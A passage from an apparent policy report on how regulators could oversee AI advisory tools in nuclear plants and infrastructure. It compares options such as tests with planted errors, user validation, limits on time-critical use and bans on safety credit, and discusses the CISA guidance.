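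A regulator would therefore also need to know the tool's error rate. Tests with planted errors can't measure it, because the trainers choose how many errors to plant. The figures support a narrower rule than the proposed one. If tests show heavy reliance, the company would have to show how often the tool is wrong in the situations where people depend on it.

These measurements could also fill a gap in nuclear plants' risk models. *Report 3* notes that the NRC's framework has no AI-specific figures for human reliability analysis, the method for estimating how often operators make mistakes. A plant that had run the experiment could use 7.75% in its model instead of a guess.

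#### Planting errors realistically

The planted errors must resemble those the tool really makes. A crew that easily rejects an absurd recommendation may still accept a plausible diagnosis based on a drifting sensor. A company could collect its tool's mistakes from the past year and replay them. A new tool has no such record, so trainers would have to feed it faulty data and use whatever it produced.

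Bye goes further and suggests that a system could keep operators alert by giving them good and bad advice in random order, using a language model's tendency to invent things to produce the bad advice. He calls this a "wild idea", and no plant should give a crew false advice during a real emergency. It would be less risky for work that can wait. Airport security software already inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. A plant could similarly insert false maintenance recommendations, provided the software revealed each one before anyone acted on it.

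### What CISA and its partners advise

The December 2025 guidance is voluntary. The agencies warn that if staff rely too much on AI, they may overlook safety information that the AI has missed and lose the skill to run equipment without it. Their advice to companies includes training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses, setting thresholds for returning to conventional systems, requiring vendors to disclose any sign that their product can give improper advice, and negotiating terms for when they can switch AI features off.

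For AI that only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest that operators and engineers put the recommendations through the company's existing change management process. This is the closest the guidance comes to the reliance proposal, since the company would handle advice like any other proposed change. The process should work well for a recommendation to alter a pump's speed or an alarm setting. But a recommendation to leave a pump alone proposes no change, so it might never enter the process. A company also could not put 400 defect-report ratings a shift through a formal change review.

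The agencies give a predictive maintenance example in which a fictional company wants AI to detect generator failures 30 days in advance. The only risk they list is that a mistaken prediction could lead the company to replace equipment too early. The company measures success by 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. It also asks for reliable failure detection but gives no figure for it. A tool that rarely raised an alert could keep costs low for a year or more while missing a worn part. The example should also measure the share of failures that the tool did not predict.

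The guidance also separates the testing of AI from the training of people. Its testing section covers the software and the equipment around it, but doesn't propose a test of how often trained staff accept a wrong output. A company would need such a test to know whether the training had worked.

### Options short of full licensing

Regulators have several options that cost less than treating an adviser as a controller. The table compares how each option would handle two failures: an adviser that gives a wrong diagnosis in an emergency, and monitoring software that misses a fault in a standby pump.

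| Option | Wrong diagnosis in an emergency | Missed fault in a standby pump | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class tools by the decision they feed | Review before installation may find the weakness | Covered only if the classes include maintenance | Disputes over classes |
| Validate the tool with its users | Tests show whether crews catch it, in the situations tried | Hard to test, because a fault can take months to develop | Simulator and staff time |
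| Limit time-critical use | Crews do not consult the tool | No effect | No help when time is shortest |
| Monitor reliance, with inspection | Regular tests reveal growing dependence | Sample checks of "healthy" pumps can reveal misses | Continuing tests and records |
| Report near misses | Helps only after someone notices an error | Helps after the pump fails a test | Paperwork, and fear of blame |
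| Ban safety credit for the tool | Other safeguards stay, but crews may still believe the tool | Required pump tests stay in place | Loss of some efficiency gains |

Classifying systems by the decision they inform would put the emergency adviser under stricter requirements without anyone having to measure reliance first. *Graded Autonomy Tiers* would require a passive display to meet the NRC's guidelines for screen design and be screened under the change rule. An adviser for normal operation would also need a human-factors review and an analysis of how it affects operators' errors. For an emergency adviser, the company would have to show that the advice was independent of other sources, add checks before any safety-significant recommendation, and run a program to maintain operators' skills.

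The tiers suit control rooms better than maintenance offices. Classifying a tool by the decision it informs would work better, because the advice "keep this emergency pump in service" would then receive the same scrutiny on a planner's laptop as on a control room screen. Bye expects human oversight to be easier in maintenance because engineers have more time, though he acknowledges that maintenance can leave hidden faults in a plant. The extra time helps only if someone checks the pump itself. A tool can also move between classes. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a company that trains software to spot fires in a non-safety building and is then tempted to use it in a room of safety-related equipment.

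Validation with users is the most direct way to find out whether human approval works. If six crews of five people each spent two days on it, the plant would use 60 person-days plus instructors' time, which is a lot for a small plant unless several plants share the results. A short repeat test for each major version of the model would take less time than a new validation, though it might miss a weakness in a situation it didn't cover.

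**Limits on time-critical use** are the easiest to inspect. A company would state how long a proper check takes, and crews would not use the tool when they had less time than that. *Report 3* recommends that operators form their own assessment before they consult the AI, and the time this takes is a natural minimum. The limit would prevent crews from using the tool when nobody could correct it. It would also rule out the tool in cases like the flooding pump room, where only a correct recommendation could save the pump with 20 minutes left. A regulator could allow an exception if the company had shown that the tool's error rate was below the break-even point for that task.

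Monitoring reliance over time would catch changes that a single test before installation can't, such as a crew that checks the tool's advice less each year. The CISA agencies already recommend logging a maintenance tool's inputs, outputs and time stamps. Even if the log included each person's response, it would mostly show people agreeing with the tool. Inspectors would learn more from several years of a plant's results on tests with planted errors. Staff may fear that managers will use their scores against them, so it would be sensible to report results for the plant as a whole.

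Near-miss reports help find faults in a tool, but they are a poor way to compare its users. Suppose two plants each receive 50 wrong recommendations. Staff at the first plant catch and report 45, and staff at the second catch and report 10. With fewer reports, the second plant's record looks better, though its staff accepted 40 wrong recommendations and the first plant's accepted 5. A regulator should use these reports to warn other users of the same tool, and should treat a plant that reports nothing as a reason to test its crews.

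**A ban on safety credit** would require a company to show that its plant or grid was safe without the tool. Bye makes a related point, that a safety claim may rest on conventional systems and not on the AI. The ban would be easy for regulators to enforce, and it would stop a company from using an untested monitor to justify fewer pump tests. But it would apply only to the written safety case. As under Part 53, a tool for which the company claims no credit could even be regulated more lightly, and operators might then lose the ability to manage without it. To be effective in practice, the ban would need regular tests in which crews work without the tool.

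Classifying tools by the decisions they inform and testing their users would do the most to address both kinds of failure, and neither requires the regulator to classify an advisory tool as a controller. Treating the tool as if it had made the decision would be the last step, and makes sense if users follow wrong advice, have too little time to recover, and work for a company that can't show the tool's error rate is low enough. The suppliers' accident tool for the shift technical advisor would probably reach that step, because severe accidents are so rare that its error rate would have to be estimated almost entirely from simulations, and because the advisor's role is to give the crew an independent view.
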